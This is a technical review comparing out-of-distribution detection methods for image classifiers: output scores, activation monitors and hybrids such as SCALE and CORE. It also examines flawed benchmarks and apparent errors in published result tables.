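More accurate networks do not always detect OOD images better. The ViT-B and Swin-T that Zhang and colleagues tested classified about 81% of ImageNet-1K images correctly, five percentage points more than their ResNet-50, but showed no clear advantage in OOD detection. Relative Mahalanobis distance worked much better on the transformers than on the ResNet-50, while ASH and ReAct worked worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that results also depended on pre-training. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K helped feature-based methods a great deal, while networks that started from CLIP were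 among the most accurate but detected OOD images surprisingly badly.

Zhang and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabeled images. They kept its features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top. With both MSP and MaxLogit, it detected near-OOD and far-OOD images better than a network of the same size trained on ImageNet-1K labels, and it classified familiar images more accurately. CLIP, used without further training, was better on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed.

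The DINOv2 result shows that better features can improve an output score's performance without changing how the score is calculated. It doesn't show whether an activation monitor would have gained more, because Zhang and colleagues compared only detectors that also work with untrained CLIP. DINOv2's large training set may also have included objects labeled as new in the test.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, an independent comparison from 2025, covers convolutional networks and a fine-tuned vision transformer. It concludes that the learned features largely determine how well detection works.

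### Familiar objects in the OOD sets

All these comparisons assume that the OOD images are unfamiliar, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet-1K objects in 59.5% of the images they checked from Places, 57.0% of those from Species and 20.2% of those from ImageNet-O, besides the 41.6% in SSB-hard. Some whole classes overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places, which contains the ImageNet-1K class "hay". In other images the familiar object is incidental, such as a plate in a photograph of a table knife.

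The effect on the scores can be large. Suppose that a share p of an OOD set shows familiar objects, and that a perfect detector treats those pictures like any other familiar picture and ranks every truly new one below them. Its AUROC is then

(1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2

because it orders half of the pairs with a mislabelled picture correctly by chance. For SSB-hard this gives a limit of about 79%. At a threshold that passes 95% of familiar pictures, the same detector would appear to miss about 40% of the set.

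Real detectors can exceed that limit. The *CORE* paper's method reached 83.1% on SSB-hard with the Swin-B. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked only 400 images, but sampling error would raise the limit to about 82% at most. A detector can exceed it only by ranking many pictures with familiar objects as less familiar than ordinary ImageNet pictures. That ranking is correct under the dataset's labels but a mistake under the stricter rule of Bitterwolf and colleagues.

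With a ViT, the mislabelled pictures had also made the activation monitor's advantage over MSP look smaller than it was. Removing pictures with familiar objects from Species lowered the miss rate by 25.6 points for MSP and by 33.2 points for the monitor, Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points.

NINCO avoids this problem, and its 64 classes also show where a good detector fails. Mahalanobis distance on the ViT missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network tended to label "sea lion", and 84% of doughnuts, which it tended to label "bagel". A network can recognise the fur seals, since a ViT trained on the larger ImageNet-21K class list, which includes "fur seal", identified 92% of them.

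Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 kinds of synthetic image that any detector should catch, such as the plain black or grey pictures that a covered or broken camera could produce. A detector fails one of these tests if it misses more than 10% of the images. Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. On a ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet-1K, Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP rejected them all. Scaling the features to the same length, as MDS++ does, fixed such failures on the three networks that Müller and Hein tested.

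### Rankings that change with the dataset

Even on clean test sets, the better method can depend on which datasets are compared. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance on 16 pairs of a familiar dataset and an OOD dataset, using a ResNet-34 throughout and choosing all settings without OOD images. Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 pairs and a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12.

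Tajwar and colleagues then repeated the experiments with a tenth of the training data. Mahalanobis distance now beat MSP on only seven pairs and ODIN on three. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix, which takes many images. A tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is 5,000 images for 512 features, and by the earlier approximation for Gaussian data, the smallest estimated variance would be less than half its true value. The network was also trained on less data, so this test doesn't isolate the effect on the monitor as the *CORE* calibration test does.

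To avoid estimating a covariance, they proposed averaging the squared distances from a new image to a sample of images from each class and taking the smallest average. This beat Mahalanobis distance on ten of the 16 pairs with the reduced data, but on only four with the full data.

Two artificial examples show why no ranking can hold for every dataset. Each has two classes of points on a plane, and a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour rule both classify every in-distribution test point correctly.

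In the first example, the unfamiliar points lie far from both the familiar points and the boundary between the classes. The classifier assigns them higher confidence than any familiar point, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the second example, the unfamiliar points lie near the boundary, close to a few stray familiar points. MSP has an AUROC of 100% there, and the distance has an AUROC of 32.5%.

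Tajwar and colleagues did not test MaxLogit, but it would probably fail in their first example too, because a linear classifier's largest logit usually grows with distance from the decision boundary. Their examples don't show which situation is more common in practice, but near-OOD images on convolutional networks look more like the second example, and far-OOD images look more like the first.

### A test on plankton

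Most benchmarks reuse the same few collections of everyday photographs. Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, tested 22 methods on underwater images from Daya Bay in China. They used 54 categories as familiar classes and 26 other kinds of plankton and similar organisms as near-OOD. One far-OOD group consisted of bubbles, particles and similar clutter from the same camera system, and another of seven general datasets, including CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. They trained nine networks from scratch, three times each. The AUROCs were:

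| Detector | Other plankton (near) | Bubbles and particles (far) | General datasets (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.4% | 93.5% | 87.6% |
| MaxLogit | 94.7% | 87.7% | 94.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 94.9% | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93.4% | 96.7% | 99.98% |
| ViM | 96.3% | 97.6% | 99.97% |

The monitors again have their clearest advantage on far-OOD images. On near-OOD images, MaxLogit falls between the two monitors. With thresholds that accept 95% of familiar plankton, MaxLogit misses 24% of the other plankton, compared with 23% for ViM and 45% for Mahalanobis distance.

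These figures are probably too high, because Han and colleagues report each method's result on whichever network gave it the best test score. An engineer who has to choose a network in advance could not count on the same result.

The selection also makes some comparisons unfair. Each score's far-OOD results come from the network with the best average over both groups. For MaxLogit, this was a vision transformer, the least accurate of the nine networks. It classified 90.5% of familiar images correctly, compared with about 95% or 96% for the others. MSP's results come from a convolutional network, DenseNet-201. MaxLogit's low figure on bubbles and particles may therefore be due more to the network than to MaxLogit itself.

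Near-perfect results on the general datasets are weak evidence that a detector will work well as a plankton monitor. A photograph of a house or a digit differs from an underwater image in lighting, background and camera as well as in content, so a detector can succeed by using any of these differences. Images of bubbles taken with the same camera are a harder and more useful test.

### Leaderboards and newer tests

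Zhang and colleagues excluded resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet from OpenOOD because visible artefacts made them trivial to detect, but the CIFAR-100 comparison in *CORE* still includes a resized LSUN. On that set, using the ResNet-18, ComboOOD, which adds Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances, scored 99.0% and MaxLogit scored 85.0%. On CIFAR-10, whose images come from the same original collection as CIFAR-100, ComboOOD scored 76.3% and MaxLogit scored 79.3%. ComboOOD's high overall average on this network is therefore weak evidence that it can detect new classes.

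The benchmark's public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), went online in June 2023 and lists more than 35 methods and their combinations. Developers can submit results for their own methods. The shared evaluation program makes these results easier to compare than figures from separate papers. But each ranking applies to one dataset and one network, and ASH's results show that it may predict little about a method's ranking on another.

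Two papers from autumn 2026 address the test images. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes an inflated gain in detection to which dataset an image comes from rather than to the novelty of its contents. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) draws its OOD benchmark from within the ImageNet-1K validation set, so familiar and unfamiliar images share a source and a detector has fewer differences in collection and processing to rely on.

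## What have direct tests of runtime activation monitors against output scores shown?

The benchmark comparisons above leave out the box, on-off and Gaussian monitors. Researchers in formal verification usually test these monitors on small networks and against one another. Only a few studies compare them with an output score, and some of those contain errors large enough to change the result.

### The original papers

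Henzinger and colleagues compared their box monitor with a threshold on softmax confidence. For different values of k, they trained networks on the first k classes of a dataset and treated the remaining classes as new. The datasets were handwritten digits, pictures of clothes, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. They also tested the on-off monitor on the digits and clothes.

They report that softmax confidence did badly when the network knew only a few classes. With three known kinds of clothing, for example, the network tended to give new kinds almost no probability for at least one of the three classes, just as it did for familiar ones. Only a high threshold could reject them. Henzinger and colleagues used α = 0.9 and α = 0.99, and adjusted both for the number of classes n:

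threshold = 1/n + α(1 − 1/n)

With two classes, an α of 0.9 gives a threshold of 0.95.

The results, published as bar charts, don't show which signal is better. The softmax thresholds were fixed, while the box sizes depended on the training data, so the detectors had different false alarm rates. A fairer test would have adjusted the softmax threshold until both detectors flagged the same share of familiar images. The paper also has no results for MaxLogit, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in the same year.

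Henzinger and colleagues point out that a softmax threshold is itself a simple box monitor. Its box limits the predicted class's probability to the range from α to 1 and doesn't limit the others. A MaxLogit threshold is also a box around the logits, with a single lower limit. An ordinary box monitor differs from both because it can use earlier layers and sets a lower and an upper limit for every neuron.

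Hashemi and colleagues tested their 2021 Gaussian monitor only against the box monitor. They matched the two monitors' false alarm rates, but they define that rate as the share of alarms that are false, so it depends on the mix of images in the test. For example, a monitor might flag 5% of familiar digits and 80% of new ones in a test with 1,000 images of each digit. If nine of the ten digits are familiar, 450 of 1,250 alarms are false, or 36%. If only two are familiar, 100 of 6,500 alarms are false, or 1.5%. The definition is fair to both monitors, but readers cannot compare these rates directly with the usual false alarm rate of an output score.

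The 2024 study by Hashemi and colleagues compares only activation monitors. On a network for German traffic signs, with thresholds that passed 90% of correctly classified signs, the clustered Gaussian monitor flagged 75% of CIFAR-10 images, 77% of textures and 63% of Chinese traffic signs. The 2021 version flagged 70%, 73% and 49%, respectively. The clustered monitor flagged only 15% of textures on the CIFAR-10 network, so its performance varies widely between networks. Because the study didn't test an output score on the same networks, it can't show whether monitoring activations was worth the extra effort.

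### Object detection

A car's vision system has to locate several objects in one image as well as name them. In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022) adapted the Gaussian monitor to PolyYolo, a network that draws a box around each object it finds. They argue that MaxLogit doesn't transfer directly to this task because some parts of an image belong to no class. They leave adapting MaxLogit and comparing it with their monitor to future work.

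Their monitor uses one range per neuron for all images, because a street scene usually contains several classes at once. They computed the ranges from 500 street photographs in Cityscapes and counted, for each of 100 further photographs, how many neurons fell outside their ranges. The monitor flags a new image if at most 5% of those 100 photographs have at least as many neurons out of range. The table shows how many of 100 images it flagged when it monitored the last activation layer:

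| Images | Flagged out of 100 |
|---|---|
| New Cityscapes photographs | 3 |
| Cityscapes with weak noise (variance 0.02) | 7 |
| Cityscapes with stronger noise (variance 0.04) | 91 |
| KITTI, street photographs from another car | 100 |
| A2D2, street photographs from another car | 100 |

KITTI and A2D2 both show ordinary street scenes, so under the usual convention most of the monitor's alarms on them would be false, although Hashemi and colleagues count these results as successes. The monitor seems to respond to the camera and image processing rather than to new kinds of object. It also failed to flag most of the images with weak noise, although that noise made PolyYolo miss many objects.

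### Boxes against ODIN

In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) compared a box monitor with ODIN and with a third monitor that tries to reconstruct the input picture and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 100,000 parameters, and tuned all three monitors using only familiar data.

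Ferreira and colleagues ran 79 tests and scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for guessing and −1 for a detector that is always wrong. ODIN came first in more tests than either of the other two methods, but the differences were not statistically significant. They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than guessing.

Only three of the 79 tests involve new classes. The others mostly use familiar pictures altered by effects such as snow, fog and rotation, so the overall ranking is weak evidence of how well the methods detect new objects. The box monitor was also weaker than the original. Ferreira and colleagues reduced the activations to two dimensions before building the boxes, whereas Henzinger and colleagues set limits for every neuron in the layer and used two dimensions only to illustrate the method.

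The results for new classes also contain inconsistencies:

| Familiar images | New images | Monitor | MCC | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | Belgian signs | Box | 0.23 | 61% | 90% | 24% |
| | | ODIN | 0.03 | 99% | 100% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | German signs | Box | 0.11 | 72% | 84% | 20% |
| | | ODIN | 0.23 | 61% | 90% | 24% |
| German signs | CIFAR-10 | Box | 0.15 | 79% | 91% | 82% |
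| | | ODIN | 0.07 | 100% | 98% | 17% |

ODIN's results in the second test are the same as the box monitor's in the first, which suggests a copying error. ODIN also appears to flag nearly every familiar sign in the first and third tests. That is hard to believe, because Ferreira and colleagues set its threshold to the lowest score of any training image, which should cause very few false alarms.

The precision figures suggest that the ODIN and box monitor rows define "positive" differently in the third test. A detector that labels almost every image positive has a precision close to the true share of positive images in the test. ODIN's figures imply that this share is about 17%, while the box monitor's imply about 80%. A test with the 12,600 German signs held out from training and all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would contain 17% familiar and 83% new images, so the ODIN row probably treats the familiar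 signs as positive. ODIN would then have wrongly flagged 2% of the signs and missed practically all the CIFAR-10 images.

The same mix-up seems to affect the tests with altered pictures. According to the tables, the box monitor flagged every image in the CIFAR-10 tests with snow, fog and rotation, with a precision of 14%. But flagging every image should give a high precision, because these tests include altered versions of the whole dataset and only a fifth of the familiar data unaltered. The reported figure fits a monitor that accepted every image, with the familiar ones counted as positive.

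Calling the other group positive doesn't change the MCC, so the overall ranking could still hold despite these errors. But at least one MCC is also wrong. ODIN's is given as 0.07 in the third test, even though its recall is not higher than its false positive rate, which a positive MCC requires. These errors and the simplified boxes make the study weak evidence for either signal.

### Mirror-image results in Monitizer

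In *Monitizer*, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) tested 19 detectors on a small, fully connected network trained on MNIST. They used a program, also called Monitizer, that sets up, tunes and compares monitors. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the energy score had an AUROC of 75% and MaxLogit had 25%.

Such a gap is very unlikely to be real, since the two scores were within 0.1 points of each other on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 networks. In all twelve rows of Monitizer's full table, their AUROCs add up to 99% or 100%, such as 91% and 9% on house numbers, and 21% and 79% on digits with inverted colours.

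A reversed sign would produce this pattern, because it turns an AUROC of 75% into 25%. The faulty score is probably MaxLogit, since the energy score agrees well with softmax confidence, which had an AUROC of 78% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The entropy of the softmax probabilities also looks reversed. It should rank inputs in much the same way as softmax confidence, but the two AUROCs add up to between 98% and 104% in every row.

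This diagnosis is an inference from the printed numbers; Azeem and colleagues don't mention a sign error. If it is right, other columns may have the same fault. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 2%, ViM 3% and the Gaussian monitor 6%. The next table shows each printed AUROC and, after the arrow, its value with the sign reversed:

| Test images | Energy score | MaxLogit | Nearest neighbours | ViM | Gaussian monitor |
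|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 25% → 75% | 2% → 98% | 3% → 97% | 6% → 94% |
| Clothes | 78% | 22% → 78% | 10% → 90% | 27% → 73% | 14% → 86% |
| Japanese characters | 82% | 18% → 82% | 10% → 90% | 14% → 86% | 16% → 84% |
| House numbers | 91% | 9% → 91% | 9% → 91% | 10% → 90% | 6% → 94% |
| Inverted digits | 21% | 79% → 21% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| Digits with Gaussian noise | 65% | 35% → 65% | 48% → 52% | 46% → 54% | 48% → 52% |
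| Adversarially altered digits | 94% | 6% → 94% | 27% → 73% | 23% → 77% | 21% → 79% |

With the signs of all four scores reversed, nearest neighbours average 93% over the first three sets, which contain new classes. The Gaussian monitor averages 88%, ViM 85% and MaxLogit 78%. MaxLogit would do better on noisy digits and on adversarial ones, whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly to mislead the network.

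The inverted digits show the biggest difference. MNIST images are mostly black, so inverting them makes most pixels bright. This probably increases the activations and the largest logit, as with the scaled-up noise of Hein and colleagues. MaxLogit would then score most inverted digits as more familiar than ordinary ones, while an activation monitor could detect that the activations are outside their normal range.

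Another result in the same paper supports the correction for the Gaussian monitor. A tuned version passed 71% of familiar digits and flagged 99% of CIFAR-10 photographs. If it used one threshold on a score, that score must correctly order at least 0.71 × 0.99, or 70%, of all pairs of one digit and one photograph. This would rule out an AUROC of 6% but not 94%. The argument isn't conclusive, because the tuned monitor may have used different layers or several thresholds.

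Nearest neighbours and ViM lack such a check. Their raw values rise with unfamiliarity, so a programmer could easily leave out the minus sign. But an AUROC far below 50% can also occur without a sign error, and a reversed sign can't explain every strange result in the table. GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, had an AUROC of 0% on CIFAR-10 photographs and 100% on adversarially altered digits, so it would fail on one of the two with either sign.

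Monitizer's later documentation doesn't resolve the matter. *Implemented Monitors* describes MaxLogit as using the highest logit to score confidence, and doesn't mention a correction to the 2024 tables. According to the developer guide, the Gaussian monitor has no single threshold and therefore no scoring function, which matters for the AUROC. In the source code, the list of detectors for AUROC tests now includes "gauss-one" but not the original Gaussian monitor.

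### A result that depends on the processor

In Monitizer's main table, two versions of Mahalanobis distance had the highest AUROCs for CIFAR-10 photographs, at 100%. Azeem and colleagues ran that test on a GPU, and when they repeated it on a CPU, the two AUROCs fell to 46% and 47%. On Japanese characters, the AUROCs fell from 98% and 97% to 53% and 50%. The other 17 detectors' results stayed the same.

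Azeem and colleagues explain that the two processors' calculations can differ by up to a millionth, which is enough to drastically change the output of a standard covariance function. But differences that small should hardly affect a covariance, because it is an average of products. A more likely cause is the unstable step of inverting the covariance matrix.

Either way, the results don't show how well Mahalanobis distance works on this network. In Monitizer's current source code, "mds_new" and "rmd_new" have replaced both versions in the list for AUROC tests, but the list includes no reason for the change.

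### Tuned monitors with different thresholds

Azeem and colleagues also tuned four monitors to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while passing at least 70% of familiar digits. For each monitor, the program tried random settings and kept the best. The table shows the results on separate test images:

| Monitor | Familiar digits passed | CIFAR-10 flagged | Clothes flagged | Japanese characters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
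| Gaussian | 71% | 99% | 91% | 91% |
| Energy score | 97% | 17% | 51% | 31% |
| Box | 91% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| ODIN | 83% | 2% | 14% | 15% |

The Gaussian monitor wrongly flags 29% of familiar digits, almost nine times as many as the energy score. Azeem and colleagues acknowledge that part of its advantage comes from this stricter threshold. With a higher threshold, the energy score would also have caught more photographs. The random search evidently also tuned the box monitor and ODIN poorly, because both flagged a larger share of familiar digits than of the photographs they were tuned to detect.

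A second test avoids the problem of unequal thresholds. Azeem and colleagues tuned the monitors to detect Japanese characters, this time searching a regular grid of settings for the energy score and ODIN. The Gaussian monitor passed more familiar digits than the energy score, so a stricter threshold can't explain why it also flagged more Japanese characters, clothes and inverted digits. The energy score was better at flagging noisy, blurred and rotated digits. These results appear only in a plot, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

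The ranking changed on a CIFAR-10 network, where the monitors were tuned to detect blurry images. The energy score did better than the Gaussian monitor on six kinds of unfamiliar input and worse on four. The box monitor ran out of memory.

### A graded box monitor

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, March 2026) presented a box monitor with a graded score. For each of the predicted class's boxes, it counts the monitored values that lie outside their limits, and it uses the lowest count as the score. This score gives the monitor an AUROC, which the original box monitor lacked.

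The monitor also works on convolutional layers. For each channel, it records the lowest and highest activation and the share of positions with positive activation. The boxes enclose these summaries, so moving an object within the picture has less effect than if the monitor set limits at every position.

Yahiaoui and colleagues used the trained ResNet-18 networks that OpenOOD provides, along with its test sets. Their AUROCs were:

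| Layers in the box monitor | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer only | 90.0% | 92.5% | 79.6% | 83.5% |
| Plus one convolutional layer | 90.3% | 92.9% | 77.7% | 84.7% |
| Plus two (the default) | 90.7% | 94.5% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| Plus four | 90.7% | 95.5% | 76.2% | 89.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the default box monitor scores about three points higher than MaxLogit does in OpenOOD (87.5% on near out-of-distribution inputs and 91.1% on far ones), and close to what nearest neighbours scores there.

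The monitor's results with default settings may be slightly too high, because Yahiaoui and colleagues compared layers and other options on the OOD sets used in the benchmark. But even the version that uses only the last hidden layer beats MaxLogit by 2.5 points on near-OOD images, about five times the standard deviation of MaxLogit's result across training runs. Its 1.4-point lead on far-OOD images is less certain.

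On CIFAR-100, adding earlier layers improved far-OOD detection by more than six points but worsened near-OOD detection. Earlier layers respond more to edges, colours and textures, which differ little between CIFAR-100 and its near-OOD sets.

The most reliable evidence that monitors of this kind can beat output scores comes from the near-OOD result on CIFAR-10 and the Gaussian monitor's lead over the energy score on new classes for MNIST. Both results come from networks with only ten classes. Nearest neighbours lost a similar lead on ImageNet-200, so the advantage of boxes or Gaussian ranges may not carry over to networks with more classes.

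## Does combining outputs and activations beat either alone?

The largest logit depends on the features in only one direction, that of the predicted class's weights. *CORE* uses this fact to split a picture's penultimate features z into a part along the predicted class's weight vector w and a remainder at right angles to it:

z∥ = (z · w / ‖w‖²) w

z⊥ = z − z∥

Suppose w is (1, 0), a familiar picture has features (5, 3) and an unfamiliar one has (5, −3). Both have a largest logit of 5, so MaxLogit can't separate them. Their remainders are (0, 3) and (0, −3). If the remainders of familiar pictures in this class usually point towards (0, 1), the cosine between the remainder and that direction is 1 for the familiar picture and −1 for the unfamiliar one.

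*CORE*'s description of the remainder as everything the classifier discards is true only for the predicted class's logit. If a second class has weights (0, 1), its logits for the two pictures are 3 and −3, and the pictures' energy scores are 5.13 and 5.00. Scores that use the other logits therefore depend slightly on the remainder.

### Clipping, pruning and scaling

Some hybrid scores change the features and then recompute the logits, usually to calculate an energy score. They rely on a pattern in ReLU networks, where unfamiliar images often activate a few features very strongly, while familiar ones activate many features moderately.

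ReAct clips each feature at a limit c, a high percentile of the activations on familiar data:

z̃ⱼ = min(zⱼ, c)

ASH works on one picture at a time. It sets every feature up to the picture's own p-th percentile to zero and, in its most successful version, multiplies the rest by exp(r), where

r = (sum of all features) / (sum of the features above the p-th percentile)

*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) derives SCALE from ASH. SCALE keeps all the features and multiplies each one by exp(r).

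Suppose a class gives each of four features a weight of 1, ReAct clips at 3, and p is 50%. The ratio r is 1.67 for the familiar picture below and 1 for the unfamiliar one.

| Picture | Features | Original logit | ReAct | ASH | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (3, 2, 3, 2) | 10 | 10 | 31.8 | 52.9 |
| Unfamiliar | (0, 0, 11, 0) | 11 | 3 | 29.9 | 29.9 |

All three methods correct the order. ASH leaves the smallest gap because it deletes two of the features that raise the familiar picture's score. Xu and colleagues likewise found that, on an ImageNet-1K ResNet-50, pruning alone lowered the AUROC, while scaling alone raised it up to a p of 85%. On the OpenOOD tests, SCALE reached an AUROC of 81.4% on near-OOD images and 96.5% on far-OOD images, compared with 76.5% and 89.6% for MaxLogit. When 95% of familiar images were allowed to pass, SCALE missed 16.5% of far-OOD images and MaxLogit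 missed 38.2%.

Clipping and pruning can change which class has the largest logit, and each lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points in these tests. An engineer can avoid this loss by taking the predicted class from the original logits and using the edited ones only for detection.

SCALE's score is practically MaxLogit times exp(r), a measure of how evenly the picture's activations are spread. SCALE multiplies the features by exp(r), which widens the gaps between logits, so the smaller logits add less to the energy score. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) reports that scaling raised the largest logit's share of the energy score on a ResNet-50 from 97.6% to 100.0% on familiar pictures and from 92.3% to 99.9% on unfamiliar ones.

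It is less clear why r should be higher for familiar pictures. Xu and colleagues prove that r is higher for a range of percentiles if the features follow bell curves cut off at zero and the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for familiar pictures. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the condition on the ratio fails in three of OpenOOD's four standard set-ups. Yet SCALE beat the plain energy score in all four set-ups except CIFAR-10, so it helped in at least two where the condition fails.

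ReAct doesn't always help on ReLU networks either. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* reports that ReAct raised mean AUGRC, an error measure, for all nine output scores tested on a VGG-13 and a ResNet-18. ASH made almost no difference for most of the scores. The tests applied both edits before the last pooling layer, which may have affected the results.

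### Negative activations

A transformer's negative features can cancel the positive ones in the ratio r. With features of (4, 1, −2, −3) and p at 50%, the sum of all features is 0, so r is 0. Changing the last feature from −3 to 3 raises r to 0.86, although every feature keeps the same magnitude.

ASH also deletes the most negative features, even though negative features can raise a logit. For example, a feature of −3 with a weight of −2 adds 6. ReAct limits only high values and leaves negative ones unchanged.

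Kim and colleagues replace every feature in the ratio with its absolute value, which gives an r of 1.43 for both examples. They also split the largest logit into C₊, the total of the contributions that raise it, and C₋, the total of those that lower it. What they call anti-coherence is

A = C₋ / (C₊ + C₋)

A logit of 5 might come from positive contributions of 5 and no negative ones, which gives an A of 0, or from contributions of +20 and −15, which gives an A of 0.43. Unfamiliar pictures tend to have a higher A, so the full method subtracts a multiple of A from r. It doesn't require a record of activations from familiar pictures.

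They tested these scores on ten ImageNet-1K networks and five OOD sets. Averaging their AUROCs separately for networks with and without negative features gives:

| Score | Three networks without negative features | Seven networks with negative features |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| MaxLogit | 83.4% | 76.9% |
| ReAct | 86.0% | 80.4% |
| ASH | 88.2% | 30.6% |
| SCALE | 89.1% | 63.7% |
| SCALE with absolute values | 89.1% | 80.6% |
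| Same, with anti-coherence | 89.5% | 84.2% |

Two of the seven networks, a ConvNeXt and an EfficientNet, are convolutional, so negative features cause the failures, not the transformer architecture. Taking absolute values recovers most of the performance that SCALE loses, but SCALE still scores slightly below plain MSP on these networks. Only the version with anti-coherence clearly beats MSP. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on distances in feature space still do better.

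Guglielmo and Masana replace the feature values instead of using the ratio. Their method sorts a picture's features by size, then replaces the largest with the average largest feature of familiar pictures, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. All pictures then have the same feature values in different positions, so the energy score depends only on which features are strongest. On a ViT-B, this raised the AUROC from 72.4% to 81.5%. On a ResNet-50, the AUROC was 86.6%, better than the energy score alone but worse than SCALE's 90.4%.

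### A separate score from the features

Other hybrids leave the logits as they are and add a second measurement. ViM finds the main directions in which familiar features vary and measures how much of a new picture's feature vector lies outside them:

ViM = energy score − α‖z_R‖

Here z_R is the part of the feature vector outside the main directions, and α brings the two terms to a comparable scale. For example, if familiar features lie close to a plane, with a third coordinate near zero, a picture with features (5, 3, 4) gets a penalty of 4α.

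The penalty can hurt as well as help. In the *CORE* tests on a ResNet-50, ViM raised the energy score's AUROC from 84.9% to 96.9% on Textures but lowered it from 70.3% to 63.1% on SSB-hard. A new class that resembles a known one probably uses mostly the same directions, so the penalty adds little except noise. ViM also measures only the length of z_R, so it gives the same penalty to both remainders in this section's first example, which have a length of 3 and differ only in direction.

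NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the picture's similarity to the nearest in-distribution images. An energy of 10 becomes 9 if the similarity is 0.9 and 4 if it is 0.4. On the ResNet-50, NNGuide reached an average AUROC of 85.9%, compared with 82.0% for energy and 73.0% for nearest-neighbour distance. On a ResNet-18, it reached 81.5%, no better than nearest-neighbour distance alone.

### CORE's score and its ablation

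*CORE* turns the remainder from the first example into a score. In advance, the program averages the remainders of the familiar pictures in each class to find that class's usual direction. For a new picture, it computes C, the cosine between the remainder and the usual direction of the predicted class. It then standardises C and the energy score E, using their means and standard deviations on familiar data, and adds them:

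s(x) = (E − μ_E)/σ_E + (C − μ_C)/σ_C

The standardisation matters because energy scores typically run from 5 to 30 and cosines only from −1 to 1. Without it, the mean AUROC over the five test classifiers fell by almost three points. The exact weights matter less. The mean stayed above 84% as long as each signal had between 30% and 70% of the total weight.

To see what each signal contributes, the researchers tested them separately and together:

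| Score | ResNet-18 | WideResNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | Swin-B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 | 80.6 |
| Remainder alone | 75.3 | 76.3 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 88.2 | 81.3 |
| Energy and remainder | 82.1 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 84.9 |
| MaxLogit and remainder | 82.1 | 80.7 | 86.7 | 84.2 | 90.2 | 84.8 |

Adding the output and activation signals together beat the better of the two alone on every classifier, by 1.8 to 3.6 points. MaxLogit worked almost as well as energy in the combination, so the logits below the maximum contributed very little. MSP did worse, with a mean of 82.5%.

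The paper explains the sum as an "or" rule, which flags a picture if either signal is unusually low. But in a sum, a high value of one signal can offset a low value of the other. If the energy is one standard deviation above average and the cosine is three below, the sum is −2, while the minimum is −3. A smooth version of the minimum, which is closer to a true "or", averaged 83.8%, about one percentage point less than the sum.

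The average also hides the combined score's weakness on new classes closely related to known ones. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, MaxLogit alone beat the combined score by about two points on both CIFAR-100 classifiers. On SSB-hard, MaxLogit led by 3.1 points on the ResNet-50 and 0.9 on the ViT-B, but the combined score led by 4.3 on the Swin-B. The paper attributes such losses to new classes whose remainders point in the same direction as those of a known class. SSB-hard contains familiar objects, which may explain part of the loss there but not the loss on CIFAR-10. On NINCO, which has no such objects, the combined score beat MaxLogit on all three ImageNet-1K classifiers.

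The choice of test sets also affects how CORE compares with other hybrids. On the ResNet-50, CORE shares first place with SCALE, but one of the eight sets is ImageNet-O, which puts output scores at a disadvantage on this network. Without that set, CORE falls to last among the four hybrids, averaging 85.8% against 87.4% for ReAct, 87.3% for SCALE and 86.6% for NNGuide. All four still beat MaxLogit, which averages 83.2%.

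### Decisive and insignificant directions

CORE splits the features using the weights of one class, while Zöngür and colleagues use the weights of all classes. They apply singular value decomposition to the weight matrix W. This finds perpendicular directions in feature space and ranks them by how much a step along each one changes the logits. In a ResNet-50, steps along at least 1,048 of the 2,048 directions don't change any logit.

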